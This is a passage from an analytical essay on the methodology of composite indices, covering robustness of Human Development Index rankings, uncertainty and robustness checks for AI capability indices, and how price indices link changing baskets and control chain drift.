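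However, these ranges come from only 15 of the 47 alternatives, with each country's highest and lowest ranks removed. All 15 use the arithmetic mean, so the published ranges leave out the choice that the audit had found to matter most. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted the ranges to be consistent with the index's own method. That seems like the wrong criterion, because such a range shows only how much the ranks vary for someone who already accepts the arithmetic mean, and many readers will take it to mean more.

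### Countries in the wrong category

Wolff and colleagues studied errors in the HDI for 99 countries between 1990 and 2006. At that time, UNDP classified human development as low below 0.5, medium from 0.5 to 0.8, and high from 0.8. These categories had practical consequences. The drug company Merck, for example, gave discounts of up to 90% to countries in the low category and 75% to those in the medium one.

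To measure data error, Wolff and colleagues compared the HDI as first published with the HDI recalculated by the same formula from later, revised data. The standard deviation of the difference was typically 0.026 for a country, and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. They then calculated each country's probability of being in the wrong category. For Uganda, which was just above the lower boundary, it was 46%. These probabilities add up to an expected 10.4 misclassified countries, or 11% of the total.

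The paper's best-known figure is much higher, with "up to 34%" of countries misclassified due to data error. But this includes things that most people wouldn't call data error. UNDP had changed the HDI's formula several times, and treating these changes as errors gives 21%. The 34% comes from also moving the category boundaries, which UNDP had left at 0.5 and 0.8 throughout. In 1990, Morocco and Egypt were right at the lower boundary. With the later formula and revised data, their 1990 values are 0.54 and 0.56, so Wolff and colleagues moved that boundary to 0.55. They moved the upper one to 0.70 for the same reason, and 34% of countries would change category as a result.

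That is a real problem, but it concerns how the index is constructed. The boundaries could also be updated in other ways. A referee suggested keeping as many countries as possible in the same category, which would have put the boundaries at 0.62 and 0.76.

Wolff and colleagues also simulated the ranking 10,000 times with errors from both data revisions and formula changes, and found that the average country moved by nine places. This is probably too high. Formula changes account for 86% of the variance, and they tend to move many countries' scores in the same direction, as they did for Morocco and Egypt. The simulation appears to draw each country's error independently, so scores that should move together move separately and change the ranking. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that UNDP changed the formula to improve it, so the old versions may not be reasonable alternatives to the new one.

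### Comparisons that hold for all reasonable weights

If the only doubt is about the weights, random draws aren't necessary. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from an agreed minimum and maximum for each weight. In a weighted average, the gap between two countries changes in a straight line as the weights change, so it is always smallest at one of the corners of the permitted range. If a country leads at every corner, it leads everywhere in between. With three components and weights between one sixth and one half, there are six corners, which are the six ways of assigning weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. (For the geometric mean, the same method works on the logarithms.)

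Seth and McGillivray used this to check whether countries' HDIs had really risen between 1980 and 2013. They allowed weights from 10% to 70% for health and education and from 5% to 90% for income. Only 36 of 123 countries had increases that held for all these weights in each of six successive periods. Seth and McGillivray call the results "striking" and see serious implications for how people use the HDI.

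That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because a single doubtful period is enough to exclude a country. Between 1980 and 1985, the HDI rose in 116 countries, and in 82 of them it rose under all the weights. Between 1980 and 2013, it rose in all 123 countries, and in 111 of them it rose under all the weights. Income often fell for a few years while health and schooling improved, so a short-term increase in the HDI can depend on the weights even when the long-term increase doesn't.

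### Who chooses the alternatives?

Critics of robustness analysis can object that it only moves the arbitrary choice. The analyst decides which alternatives count as defensible, and can make almost any ranking look solid or fragile by narrowing or widening the list. Earlier studies of the HDI that Seth and McGillivray summarise show how much this matters:

- If the weights can take any values at all, nearly 70% of comparisons between two countries hold.
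- If each weight has to lie between 25% and 50%, more than 90% hold.
- If the scaling, the weights and the way of combining components all vary together, only about 25% hold.

The studies cover slightly different years, but the HDI can't have changed enough to explain such a difference. Seth and McGillivray say people should agree on the limits first. This would help, but they don't say how to reach agreement, and they don't justify the limits in their own example. It isn't obvious why income's weight can be as high as 90% when the weights of health and education can't exceed 70%.

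A better reply is to publish the point at which a result changes, and let readers judge whether it is reasonable to go that far. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, propose a measure of this kind. Suppose country X leads country Y by *a* with the original weights, and *b* is Y's largest lead on any single component. If we keep a share 1 − *r* of the original weights and let someone else distribute the remaining share *r* as they like, the worst they can do to X is to put all of it on that component. X's lead is then (1 − *r*)*a* − *rb*, so X stays ahead as long as

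*r* < *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In the example, A leads B by 0.05 with equal weights and the arithmetic mean, but B leads A by 0.30 on income. The limit for *r* is therefore 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%, and A's lead is safe only if every component keeps a weight of at least 28.6%. B leads C by 0.10, and C's largest lead on any component is 0.05, so the limit is 67% and B's lead is safe as long as every weight is at least 11.1%. B's lead over C is much more secure than A's lead over B, and readers can see this without agreeing on which alternative weights to test.

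The objection is also weaker against findings of fragility than against findings of robustness. Adding alternatives can only widen the full range of a country's ranks. If two or three choices that most people find reasonable already reverse a comparison, no longer list can make it secure. But if a comparison survives, someone may still think of an alternative that reverses it. Claims of robustness should therefore always come with the list of what the analyst varied. (This reasoning doesn't apply if the analyst drops the extreme ranks, as in the responsible AI index.)

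Ravallion argued in 2011 that index producers should make better use of technology to warn users about fragile rankings. A web page that lets readers change the weights would be one way to do this, and readers, rather than the analyst, would then choose which alternative weights to try.

### What the intervals in the Epoch Capabilities Index cover

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a 90% interval for each model's capability. If the index's formula, starting assumptions and list of benchmarks are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies within that interval.

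The width depends mainly on how many scores a model has and how closely scores follow the fitted curves. Epoch AI assumes that each benchmark's noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90%. This noise includes sampling error and cases where a model is unusually good or bad at a particular benchmark.

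On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, expected scores rise by about 2 percentage points per ECI point near the middle of the curve. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an ECI estimate from one such score has a standard error of about 5 points. Sixteen independent scores of this kind reduce the standard error to 1.25 points, which gives a 90% interval of roughly ±2 points. The interval shrinks as Epoch adds benchmarks, but it doesn't account for how the result might change with a different, equally sensible list of benchmarks.

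Ho and colleagues tested how the choice of benchmarks affected results from the earlier version of the method. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the model each time. The estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 capability units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks.

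Their other checks were also fairly reassuring. Changing the benchmark that fixed the scale made little difference, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. They also compared benchmarks on which leading AI companies had reported results with the rest. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that is equivalent to less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

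The starting date mattered more. The main analysis used data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparser data from earlier years reduced the estimated trend to 0.42 units a year, just below the range from the 100 random selections. Some of the drop may reflect slower progress in those years rather than how the index was built, but anyone who quotes the trend should give the starting date.

The benchmark test measured the trend and the total spread of capabilities. The paper didn't report how individual models' ranks changed, and ranks are likely to be much less stable. In its data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equivalent to four to five months of progress. A different selection of benchmarks could easily reorder them while leaving the trend over several years almost unchanged. The published methodology for the current ECI doesn't describe a similar test for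 either trends or ranks. Clearly separate intervals for two models therefore show only that one is ahead on Epoch's selection of benchmarks.

### A robustness analysis for a capability index

Epoch could fill this gap without collecting any new data. The analysis would vary these choices together:

| Choice | Alternatives to draw from |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Use all of them, drop a random fifth, or drop a whole field such as coding |
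| Similar benchmarks | Count each one separately, or give a group of similar ones the influence of one |
| Several results for one model | Use the best one, or the one from a standard test setting |
| Lowest and highest possible score | Use 0% and 100%, or allow for guessing and faulty answers |
| Curve | Use the S-shaped curve, or a straight line cut off at both ends |
| Models included | Require at least three, four or six informative scores |

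Dropping whole fields matters because random selection usually leaves the mix of fields much the same. The second choice addresses a weakness that Ho and colleagues acknowledge, which is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence without adding any data. The third matters because they kept a model's best result when it had been tested in several settings, which favours models tested in many ways.

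A thousand draws would be enough to start with. The earlier version of the method takes a few seconds to fit, so a thousand fits would take an hour or two on one computer. The current Bayesian version is slower, but Epoch could use the earlier one for this after checking that the two give similar rankings.

Dropping benchmarks to test a ranking can remove models from the index, a problem that hardly arises with countries. UNDP has values for nearly every country on every component, but most AI models have scores on only some benchmarks. If a model has exactly four informative scores and the analyst drops a random fifth of the benchmarks, the model has only about a 41% chance of keeping all four. If it loses any, the current rule excludes it from the index. Epoch should report how often each model drops out, and compute shifts in rank only among the models that remain.

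The other problem is that Epoch would presumably set the scale by giving the same two models fixed scores in every draw. If one of them, GPT-5, did unusually well on the benchmarks that a draw left out, its ECI would stay the same, and the other models would appear to have improved. The analysis should therefore compare ranks and the order of pairs of models, not ECI points.

Epoch could then publish four things:

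- the full range of each model's ranks, and the narrower range that contains 90% of the draws
- for each pair of leading models, the share of draws in which the first is ahead
- the share of the variance in the rank shift due to each choice, alone and with its interactions
- the scores and code, so that others can add alternatives

An index's builders should also run the analysis once varying only the sampling error and once varying only the construction choices, because more testing would reduce the sampling error but not the variation due to those choices. They should publish the list of alternatives before looking at the results, so that nobody can suspect them of leaving out inconvenient ones. The share of draws in which one model ranks above another isn't the probability that it is better, since that share depends on how often the analyst draws each alternative.

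Artificial Analysis could start with a much simpler check for its Intelligence Index. Suppose one model leads another by 10 and 6 points in two of the four equally weighted categories and trails by 2 and 6 in the others, which puts it 2 points ahead overall. By Foster and colleagues' formula, the limit for *r* is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. The company could note beside the comparison that the lead holds as long as every category keeps a weight of at least 18.75%.

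## How does a price index continue when its basket changes?

The components of a long-running index go out of date. Tape recorders once belonged in a consumer price index (CPI), but few households buy them now. Statistical offices therefore replace the basket every few years and join the new series to the old one. Companies that test AI models replace their benchmarks much more often, so this method could be useful to them if it works for benchmark scores.

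### What a price index holds fixed

A price index has to compare the same purchases over time, so statistical offices hold both the products and the quantities fixed. Price collectors follow the same variety of a product, such as one brand of white bread, for as long as it stays typical of what people buy. *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's guidance for statistical offices, calls the ratio of a variety's prices in two periods its price relative. If the price of the bread rises from $2 to $3, its price relative is 1.5.

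The quantities determine how much each price relative counts. In this invented example, a household buys only bread and coffee:

| | Year b | Year 0 | Year t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Loaves bought | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Price of a packet of coffee | $4.50 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Packets bought | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The standard formulas for the price change from year 0 to year t differ in which year's quantities they use. In these formulas, *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, Σ means the sum over all products, and the superscripts mark the year (they aren't exponents).

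| Index | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σ*p*ᵗ*q*⁰ / Σ*p*⁰*q*⁰ | 500 / 400 = 1.25 |
| Paasche | Σ*p*ᵗ*q*ᵗ / Σ*p*⁰*q*ᵗ | 480 / 400 = 1.20 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 1.225 |
| Lowe | Σ*p*ᵗ*q*ᵇ / Σ*p*⁰*q*ᵇ | 520 / 400 = 1.30 |

The Laspeyres index uses the basket of year 0, which overstates the increase in the cost of living because the household bought less bread when its price rose. The Paasche index uses the basket of year t and understates the increase. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two and is one of three formulas that the IMF recommends as targets in *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*.

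Statistical offices can't calculate a Fisher index every month because it requires current quantities, which come from household surveys that take a year or more to process. Many therefore publish a Lowe index, which uses quantities from an older survey. The Lowe index gives the highest result here because the household bought the most bread in year b, when bread was cheap.

An office can also keep the old spending shares instead of the old quantities, which produces a Young index. The household spent half its money on bread in year b, so the Young index is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. The IMF summarises studies of Danish, American and New Zealand prices that also found Lowe above Young, and both above one of the target formulas.

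The IMF recommends the Young index where consumers keep their spending shares roughly constant. The household in the example does this, yet its Young index is 2.5 percentage points above the Fisher index. The gap arises because the Young index uses an arithmetic mean of the price relatives. Their geometric mean, √(1.5 × 1), is 1.225, the same as the Fisher index.

### Three reference periods

People often speak of an index's "base year", but a price index has three reference periods:

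- The weight reference period is when households bought the quantities that determine the weights.
- The price reference period supplies the prices with which the office compares current prices.
- The index reference period is the one that the office sets to 100.

A price index can take its weights from one period, its comparison prices from another, and be set to 100 in a third. In one of the IMF's examples, the weights come from 2015, the comparison prices come from December 2017, and the index is 100 in 2010. In a Laspeyres index, the weights and the comparison prices come from the same period.

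"Rebasing" is used loosely for three different operations. One of these, re-referencing, changes only which period equals 100. In an IMF example, an index with 2012 = 100 averaged 130.133 in 2017 and stood at 131.4 that December. To set 2017 to 100, the statistical office divides every value by 1.30133, so December becomes 101.0. Inflation over the year to December is 3.0% before and after the change.

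Reweighting replaces the weights, the products or both, so it can change measured inflation. With a new basket and 2017 = 100, the index for the same December is 100.8 instead of 101.0. Linking, also called splicing, then joins the two series into one that covers the whole period.

### Linking two baskets

A link requires an overlap, which is a period when the office prices both baskets. These are the IMF's figures:

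| | Old basket, 2012 = 100 | Old basket, 2017 = 100 | New basket, 2017 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2017 | 130.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| December 2017 | 131.4 | 101.0 | 100.8 |
| January 2018 | | | 101.7 |

The office stops pricing the old basket after December, so January's value comes from the new one. Before rounding, the old basket's December value is 1.00172 times the new basket's. Multiplying the new basket's January value of 101.7 by this factor gives 101.9. Users who want to keep 2012 = 100 multiply again by 1.30133 and get 132.6. The linked series follows the old basket up to December and the new basket from then on, so January's 0.9% increase reflects only price changes in the new basket.

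The office could also link the two indices using their 2017 averages, which were 130.133 for the old index and 100 for the new one. The January index is then 101.7 × 1.30133, or 132.3. If the office keeps the old December figure of 131.4, prices seem to rise by only 0.7% in January, because the link leaves out part of the increase. Recalculating 2017 with the new basket avoids this, but inflation over the year to January is then 3.2% instead of 3.5%.

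The IMF prefers a full year of overlap between the old and new baskets when baskets change rarely. In a single month, some fruit may be out of season or unusually expensive, and linking through that month would carry those oddities into every later index value. Statistical offices that reweight every year often link through one month.

### Linked parts no longer add up to the total

In an ordinary price index, the total is a weighted average of its parts. This is no longer true after a link, as we can show by extending the bread and coffee example for another year.

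Between year 0 and year t, the Laspeyres index rose from 100 to 125. The office now reweights, giving bread and coffee half each because that is how the household spends its money in year t. In the following year, bread falls by 30% to $2.10 and coffee rises by 10% to $4.40. The cost of the new basket changes by a factor of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.9. The linked series are:

| | Year 0 | Year t | A year later |
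|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 100 | 150 | 105 |
| Coffee | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 112.5 |

The total is now higher than both of its parts, so it cannot be an average of them with positive weights. Pricing the first basket directly in the final year would give 107.5. The price changes for the two parts are correct, but the total combines a large rise in the price of bread at one weight with a large fall at another. Over many links, such gaps can build up into what statisticians call chain drift.

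Re-referencing alone can cause a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. In the IMF's figures for oils and fats, the re-referenced index for the whole group is 102.8 in September 2017. Re-referencing butter, margarine, peanut butter and vegetable oil separately, then averaging them with the old weights, gives 102.6. The old weights apply to prices measured relative to 2012, so to match the group index, each weight would have to be multiplied by that product's price change up to 2017. Offices therefore link the total and every sub-index separately, and users shouldn't rebuild one from the others.

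### How often to change the basket, and when not to link

The IMF wants statistical offices to update their weights at least every five years, and sooner if spending patterns change quickly. Many countries now do it every year or two. Between updates, the IMF suggests an annual review of every product whose share of spending has moved by more than half a percentage point.

A statistical office has to plan the overlap between baskets well ahead. In the IMF's timetable, the office surveys households in 2015 and spends 2016 processing the results and choosing products and shops. It collects prices for both baskets throughout 2017, and the new index starts in January 2018. Many products and shops are in both baskets, which limits the extra work.

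New products are harder to handle if the office wants to start the new series further back, because nobody collected their earlier prices. In two of the IMF's examples, the office assumes that brisket prices moved like stewing beef prices, and that corned beef prices moved like meat prices as a whole. Shops can rarely supply accurate prices from two or three years earlier, so an assumption like this is usually the best the office can do.

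Some changes are too large to justify linking the new series to the old one. If a country's CPI covers only cities and the statistical office adds rural areas, the IMF advises publishing the national index as a new series, because a link would assume that rural prices had moved like urban prices in all the earlier years. Even when a link is justified, the office should tell users that the two series aren't strictly comparable. The IMF notes that many people overlook such announcements but notice when the index returns to about 100, which is a reason to re-reference the index at the same time.

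### Nine versions in eleven months

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes much faster than any CPI. These are the 2026 versions in the Artificial Analysis version history:

| Version | Month | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three benchmarks replaced; four categories with 25% each |
| 4.1 | June | Three benchmarks upgraded and one removed; more weight on agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools |
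| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three benchmarks; new version of a banking test |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added; GPQA Diamond, a science test, removed; new weights |
| 4.3 | September | Harder version of Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaces the banking test |
| 4.3.1 | September | New AI judges for two benchmarks |
| 4.3.2 | September | New method of fitting Elo ratings |
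| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science added; three benchmarks removed and three upgraded; new weights |
| 5.0.1 | November | More robust grading of CritPt |

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 of its index in mid-June with nine evaluations. By the end of October, the company had removed, replaced or revised all nine. The equivalent for a price index would be to change every product in its basket in four and a half months.

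The company has good reasons for these changes. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models, and it has moved weight to private tests so that AI companies can't prepare for the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates for a while to keep the index stable during several major model launches, then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5. This is consistent with the IMF's advice to reweight more often when the data change quickly. The index differs from a price index in what happens to the series after a change.

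The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 lowered the top score, held by GPT-5.2 on both versions, from 73 to 50. Gemini 3 Pro, which had tied with it at 73, fell to 48, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 70 to 49. The old scores are from the online magazine Aigazine and the new ones from the news site The Decoder. The models hadn't got worse, so comparing a score from December with one from January would have shown nothing about progress.

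Artificial Analysis handles this by recomputing scores rather than linking. When it changed graders in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved all the model results on its site to version 4.1.1. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. In November, the company regraded every model on CritPt. The version history gives no factors for converting scores between versions.

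With version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time "on one continuous scale". The announcement gives no formula, so it doesn't show how the company joins old and new results.

Price statisticians can't go back to 2015 to check the price of brisket, but a company can give an old AI model a new test if the model is still available. If Artificial Analysis recomputes its index by running all models on the new version, users can compare the models without a link between the old and new versions.

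But companies withdraw models. Claude Fable 5 was already unavailable when version 4.1 launched with it in first place. Rerunning old models is also expensive, since a single task in version 5 costs $10.04 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting. And a test hard enough for today's models can't distinguish much older ones. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the models with downloadable weights that Artificial Analysis tested score below 10%, so several earlier generations would probably all score close to zero. A long history therefore needs both the old and new tests, and a way to connect them.

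### Why the price method fails for benchmark scores

The obvious approach is to link two versions in the same way as two baskets. Suppose models A and B have scores on both versions of an invented index, while model C came out later and has a score only on the new one:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 50 |
| C | | 58 |

A price statistician would convert C's score to the old scale by multiplying it by the ratio of a linking model's old score to its new one. With A as the link, C gets 58 × 60 / 40 = 87. With B, it gets 58 × 70 / 50 = 81.2. A straight line through A and B gives C 78, because both models scored 20 points more on the old version.

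Linking failure rates instead of success rates gives two more estimates of C's score on the old version. A's failure rate is 40% on the old version and 60% on the new one, and C's is 42% on the new one. Multiplying C's 42% by A's ratio of 40/60 gives C a failure rate of 28% on the old version, or a score of 72. Using B's failure rates instead gives a score of 74.8.

Price indices avoid this because price relatives are true ratios. A price of zero means a product is free, and a 10% increase is 10% in any currency. If the old basket's cost rises by 25% and the new basket's cost then rises by 10%, multiplying 1.25 by 1.10 makes sense. The choice of overlap month also makes little difference. In the IMF's example, the old index divided by the new one is between 1.298 and 1.306 in every month of 2017.

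An average of benchmark scores has no such natural zero. A model that scores zero has failed these particular tasks but may still have some ability, and if the tasks were harder, a more able model could also score zero. The percentage by which B beats A therefore depends on the tasks as much as on the models, and it rises from 17% on the old version to 25% on the new one.

CritPt shows how changing a benchmark's tasks can move the zero point of its scale. Its second version has 70 physics problems, but the Intelligence Index uses 40, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and five others scores 50% on the full set and 12.5% on the hard subset. A model that solves the 30 and 26 others scores 80% and 65%. The full score is therefore 4 times the hard-subset score for the first model and about 1.2 times for the second.

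A straight line works perfectly for these two models, and for any other that solves all 30 easy problems:

full score = 42.9% + 0.571 × hard score

The line fails for weaker models, however. A model that solves 20 of the easy problems and none of the hard ones scores 28.6% on the full set, but the line predicts 42.9%.

The line in the invented example also assumes that C's scores on the two versions are related in the same way as A's and B's. Suppose the old version gave 20% of its weight to an easy benchmark on which every model scored 100%. The new version changes only that benchmark, replacing it with a much harder one of the same weight on which A and B score zero. If C also scores zero on the hard benchmark, all 58 of its points come from the unchanged part, and it would have scored 78 on the old version, as the line predicts. But if C solves 40% of the hard benchmark, 8 of its 58 points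 come from there, and it would have scored only 70 on the old version, the same as B.

### Testing a link on the real index

Two models with published scores on both versions 4.3 and 5.0 make the problem look worse, because their scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, according to Artificial Analysis, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, fell from 44 to 32.

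Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score in version 5.0, at 58. Converting that score to the version 4.3 scale using the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two versions gives 53.9, while using GLM-5.3's ratio gives 79.8. A straight line through both models' scores gives 53.4, which at least looks plausible.

Two points always lie on a line, so their fit is no evidence that the line is right. But if a straight line does connect the versions, every gap between two scores has to grow by the same factor. The announcement of version 5 makes it possible to check this, because it also compares models at their lowest and highest effort settings, which control how much a model works on a task before it answers:

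| Scores compared | Gap on version 4.3 | Gap on version 5.0 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 | 9 | 25 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest and lowest effort | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest and lowest effort | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

The factors are too far apart for rounding to explain. A curve would have trouble too. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on version 5.0 run from 35 to 55, which is inside the range from GLM-5.3 to GPT-6 Astra, 32 to 57. Any curve that always rises would have to give GPT-6.1 Sol the smaller gap on version 4.3 as well, but its gap there was slightly larger. (Rounding could just about account for this one.)

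The likely reason is that version 5.0 measures a different mix of abilities. No model with released weights scores above 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. This new benchmark makes up 15% of the index, so it alone puts GLM-5.3 at least 7.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The change resembles adding rural areas to an urban CPI, where the IMF advises against linking the old and new series.

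Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 73 to 48 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 70 to 49, so they swapped places. A conversion line drawn through these two models would slope downwards, so a better score on version 4.0 would convert to a worse one on version 3.0. Models with such similar scores can't give a reliable conversion, because small differences in their strengths outweigh the difference in their overall level.

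### What a valid link needs

A capability index can still be linked across versions, but only under stricter conditions than a price index:

- The overlap consists of many models, from weak to strong and from different companies, each tested on both versions with the same settings.
- The builder estimates a line or curve from all of these models together, instead of taking a ratio from one of them.
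- The builder leaves some models out of the estimate, predicts their old scores from their new ones, and publishes the errors.
- The same line or curve works for different kinds of models, such as those with and without downloadable weights.
- The link covers only the range of scores where the overlap has models.

The IMF's reason for a full year of overlap is seasonality, which doesn't apply to AI models. Artificial Analysis could create an overlap in a few days by running both versions of its index on 20 or 30 models and publishing both sets of scores. It must already have most of these results, since its announcements compare the same models across versions. Including older models with downloadable weights would make it possible to repeat the comparison later, because no company can withdraw them.

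If the models scored on both baskets don't fit a common line or curve, the builder should end the old series and start a new one, as a statistical office would. Epoch AI's joint estimate doesn't require separate links, but it depends on the same kind of overlap.

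## When does a chained index drift, and should past values be revised?

In the previous section, an index of bread and coffee prices with just one link ended at 112.5, while pricing the first basket directly in the final year gave 107.5. Many statistical offices now receive supermarket sales data with the price and quantity of every product sold, so they could update the basket every month. This would keep the weights current but require twelve links a year, and after a few years the accumulated error can be larger than inflation.

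### A sale that leaves a mark

Price statisticians check a formula for this problem with the circularity test. If P(1,2) is the price index from month 1 to month 2, the formula passes when

P(1,2) × P(2,3) = P(1,3)

for any three months. Going through month 2 must give the same result as comparing months 1 and 3 directly. When a formula fails, the gap between the chained result and the direct one is chain drift. It is easiest to see when every price returns to its starting value, because the index should then return to 1.

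The Törnqvist index, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses in one of its chained consumer price indices, is a geometric mean of price relatives. Each product's weight is the average of its shares of spending in the two months:

P(s,t) = product over all goods of (price in t / price in s)^(average spending share in s and t)

Because the weights come from both months, the formula allows for people buying more of whatever has become cheaper. In this invented example, coffee is half price in month 2:

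| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a packet of coffee | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Packets bought | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Loaves bought | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Coffee's share of spending | 50% | 75% | 17% |

Only coffee changes price, so only its share matters. From month 1 to month 2 its average share is 62.5%, and the index is 0.5^0.625 = 0.648. From month 2 to month 3 its average share is 45.8%, and the index is 2^0.458 = 1.374. Multiplying the two gives a chained index of 0.89, an 11% fall, even though all prices are back where they began.

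The index ended below 1 because people stocked up. They bought 30 packets during the sale and hardly any afterwards, so the fall in price got a larger weight than the rise. If they had gone back to buying 10 packets in month 3, both changes would have had a weight of 62.5% and the index would have returned to 1. The error accumulates, so after six such sales the chained index would stand at exactly half its original value.

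Choosing another good formula doesn't help much. A chained Fisher index ends at 0.90 in this example, and every known formula that compares two periods at a time and lets quantities vary fails the test. Chessa (2023) points out in *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time* that an unweighted geometric mean of price relatives passes if every product has a price in every month, but it counts a product that almost nobody buys as much as a popular one.

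### Eight years of British shopping

Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, measured how large chain drift becomes. They used barcode scans of the food, drink, toiletries, cleaning products and pet food that about 30,000 British households a year brought home between 2012 and 2019. The data cover more than 300 million purchases of nearly 300,000 products in 178 categories. From these data, they computed monthly indices in three ways: by comparing each month directly with January 2012, by chaining from month to month, and with a multilateral index, which compares all the months with one another.

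A direct comparison of January 2012 with December 2019 covers only 32% of spending in the later month, because it leaves out products that households had not also bought in January 2012. Chaining avoids this problem, since a product only has to be available in two consecutive months to count.

The chained Törnqvist index fell by 16% over the period, while the multilateral version rose by 2.5%. Fox and colleagues call a fall that large implausible, and their direct index, which rose by about 3%, supports them. The direct and multilateral indices have quite different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the chained index is wrong.

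Drift was larger in individual categories. The chained index fell by more than 50% in ten of them and rose by more than 20% in nine. Drift was usually downward, as in the coffee example, but it was upward in 22 categories, with citrus fruit, apples and pears among the most extreme.

Fox and his colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Using quarters instead of months reduced the drift, presumably because a sale and the quiet weeks after it often fall in the same quarter, but it didn't eliminate it. The other remedy was to link each month to whichever earlier month had the most similar relative prices. That was usually the month before anyway, so the typical gap with the multilateral index fell only from 0.13 to 0.09 percentage points a month.

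### Comparing every month with every other

The multilateral method that performed best in the study belongs to a family called GEKS, after the statisticians Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc. Economists first used such methods to compare price levels between countries, where there is no natural order in which to chain. For a set of *T* months, the index from month 1 to month *t* is

GEKS(1,*t*) = [P(1,1) × P(1,*t*) × P(1,2) × P(2,*t*) × … × P(1,*T*) × P(*T*,*t*)]^(1/*T*)

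Each pair of factors compares month 1 with month *t* through one of the months in the set, and the index is the geometric mean of all these comparisons. This in effect gives each month a single price level, and the index between two months is the ratio of their levels. Multiplying the links together cancels the levels in between, so the index always passes the circularity test.

In the coffee example, there are three routes from month 1 to month 3. The routes through month 1 and month 3 are both just the direct comparison, which gives 1, and the route through month 2 gives 0.891. The GEKS index is the geometric mean of all three, 0.962. This is still below 1, even though GEKS has no chain drift by the definition above, because the method spreads the inconsistency over all the comparisons but can't remove it. Adding more months dilutes it further. If 22 months with the same prices and spending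 shares as month 1 were added, for a total of 25, the index would end at 0.995.

The drawback of this method is that new data change old results. With only the first two months of data, GEKS puts the index for month 2 at 0.648. When month 3 is added, GEKS also compares months 1 and 2 indirectly, through month 3, and the index for month 2 rises to 0.674, even though no price or quantity from month 2 has been corrected. A statistical office that published these results without modification would have to revise its whole history every month.

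### Why offices splice instead of revising

Statistical offices don't want to revise past values of a consumer price index. Fox and colleagues note that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Britain's Office for National Statistics leave published headline figures alone unless they find a significant error, and that this is standard practice internationally. Governments use the index to raise benefits, and some labour contracts tie wages to it. Suppose a government raises a pension of $1,000 a month by 3%, and the office later revises inflation to 2.8%. Each pensioner has received $2 a month too much, and the government must either recover the money or ignore the revision.

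The usual compromise is a rolling window. An office computes a multilateral index for, say, 25 months. When a new month arrives, the office drops the oldest month, recomputes the index for the new window, and uses it only to extend the published series. Earlier values stay as they were. The office splices the new window to the old series through a linking month that both windows contain:

new value = old window's value for the linking month × change from the linking month to the new month in the new window

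Chessa, who works at Statistics Netherlands, gives an example with two 13-month windows, covering months 0 to 12 and 1 to 13. Linking them at month 1 gives an index of 1.168 for month 13, while linking them at month 12 gives 1.166. The results differ because adding month 13 slightly changed the measured price movement between months 1 and 12. Each window passes the circularity test on its own, but the spliced series doesn't, so Chessa describes chain drift as postponed.

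How much drift returns depends on the length of the window and the linking method. Fox and colleagues compared spliced series with a multilateral index computed over all 96 months. They favour a 25-month window and the "mean splice", which takes a geometric mean of the results from all possible linking months. This protects the index against one odd month. In the median category, that combination drifted by about 0.01 percentage points a month, or 1.3 points over the whole period. Chessa tested similar methods on Dutch sales data and preferred to link on the recalculated index from half a year earlier, but also got good results from the mean splice. Windows should cover at least 13 months so that they include the same season twice.

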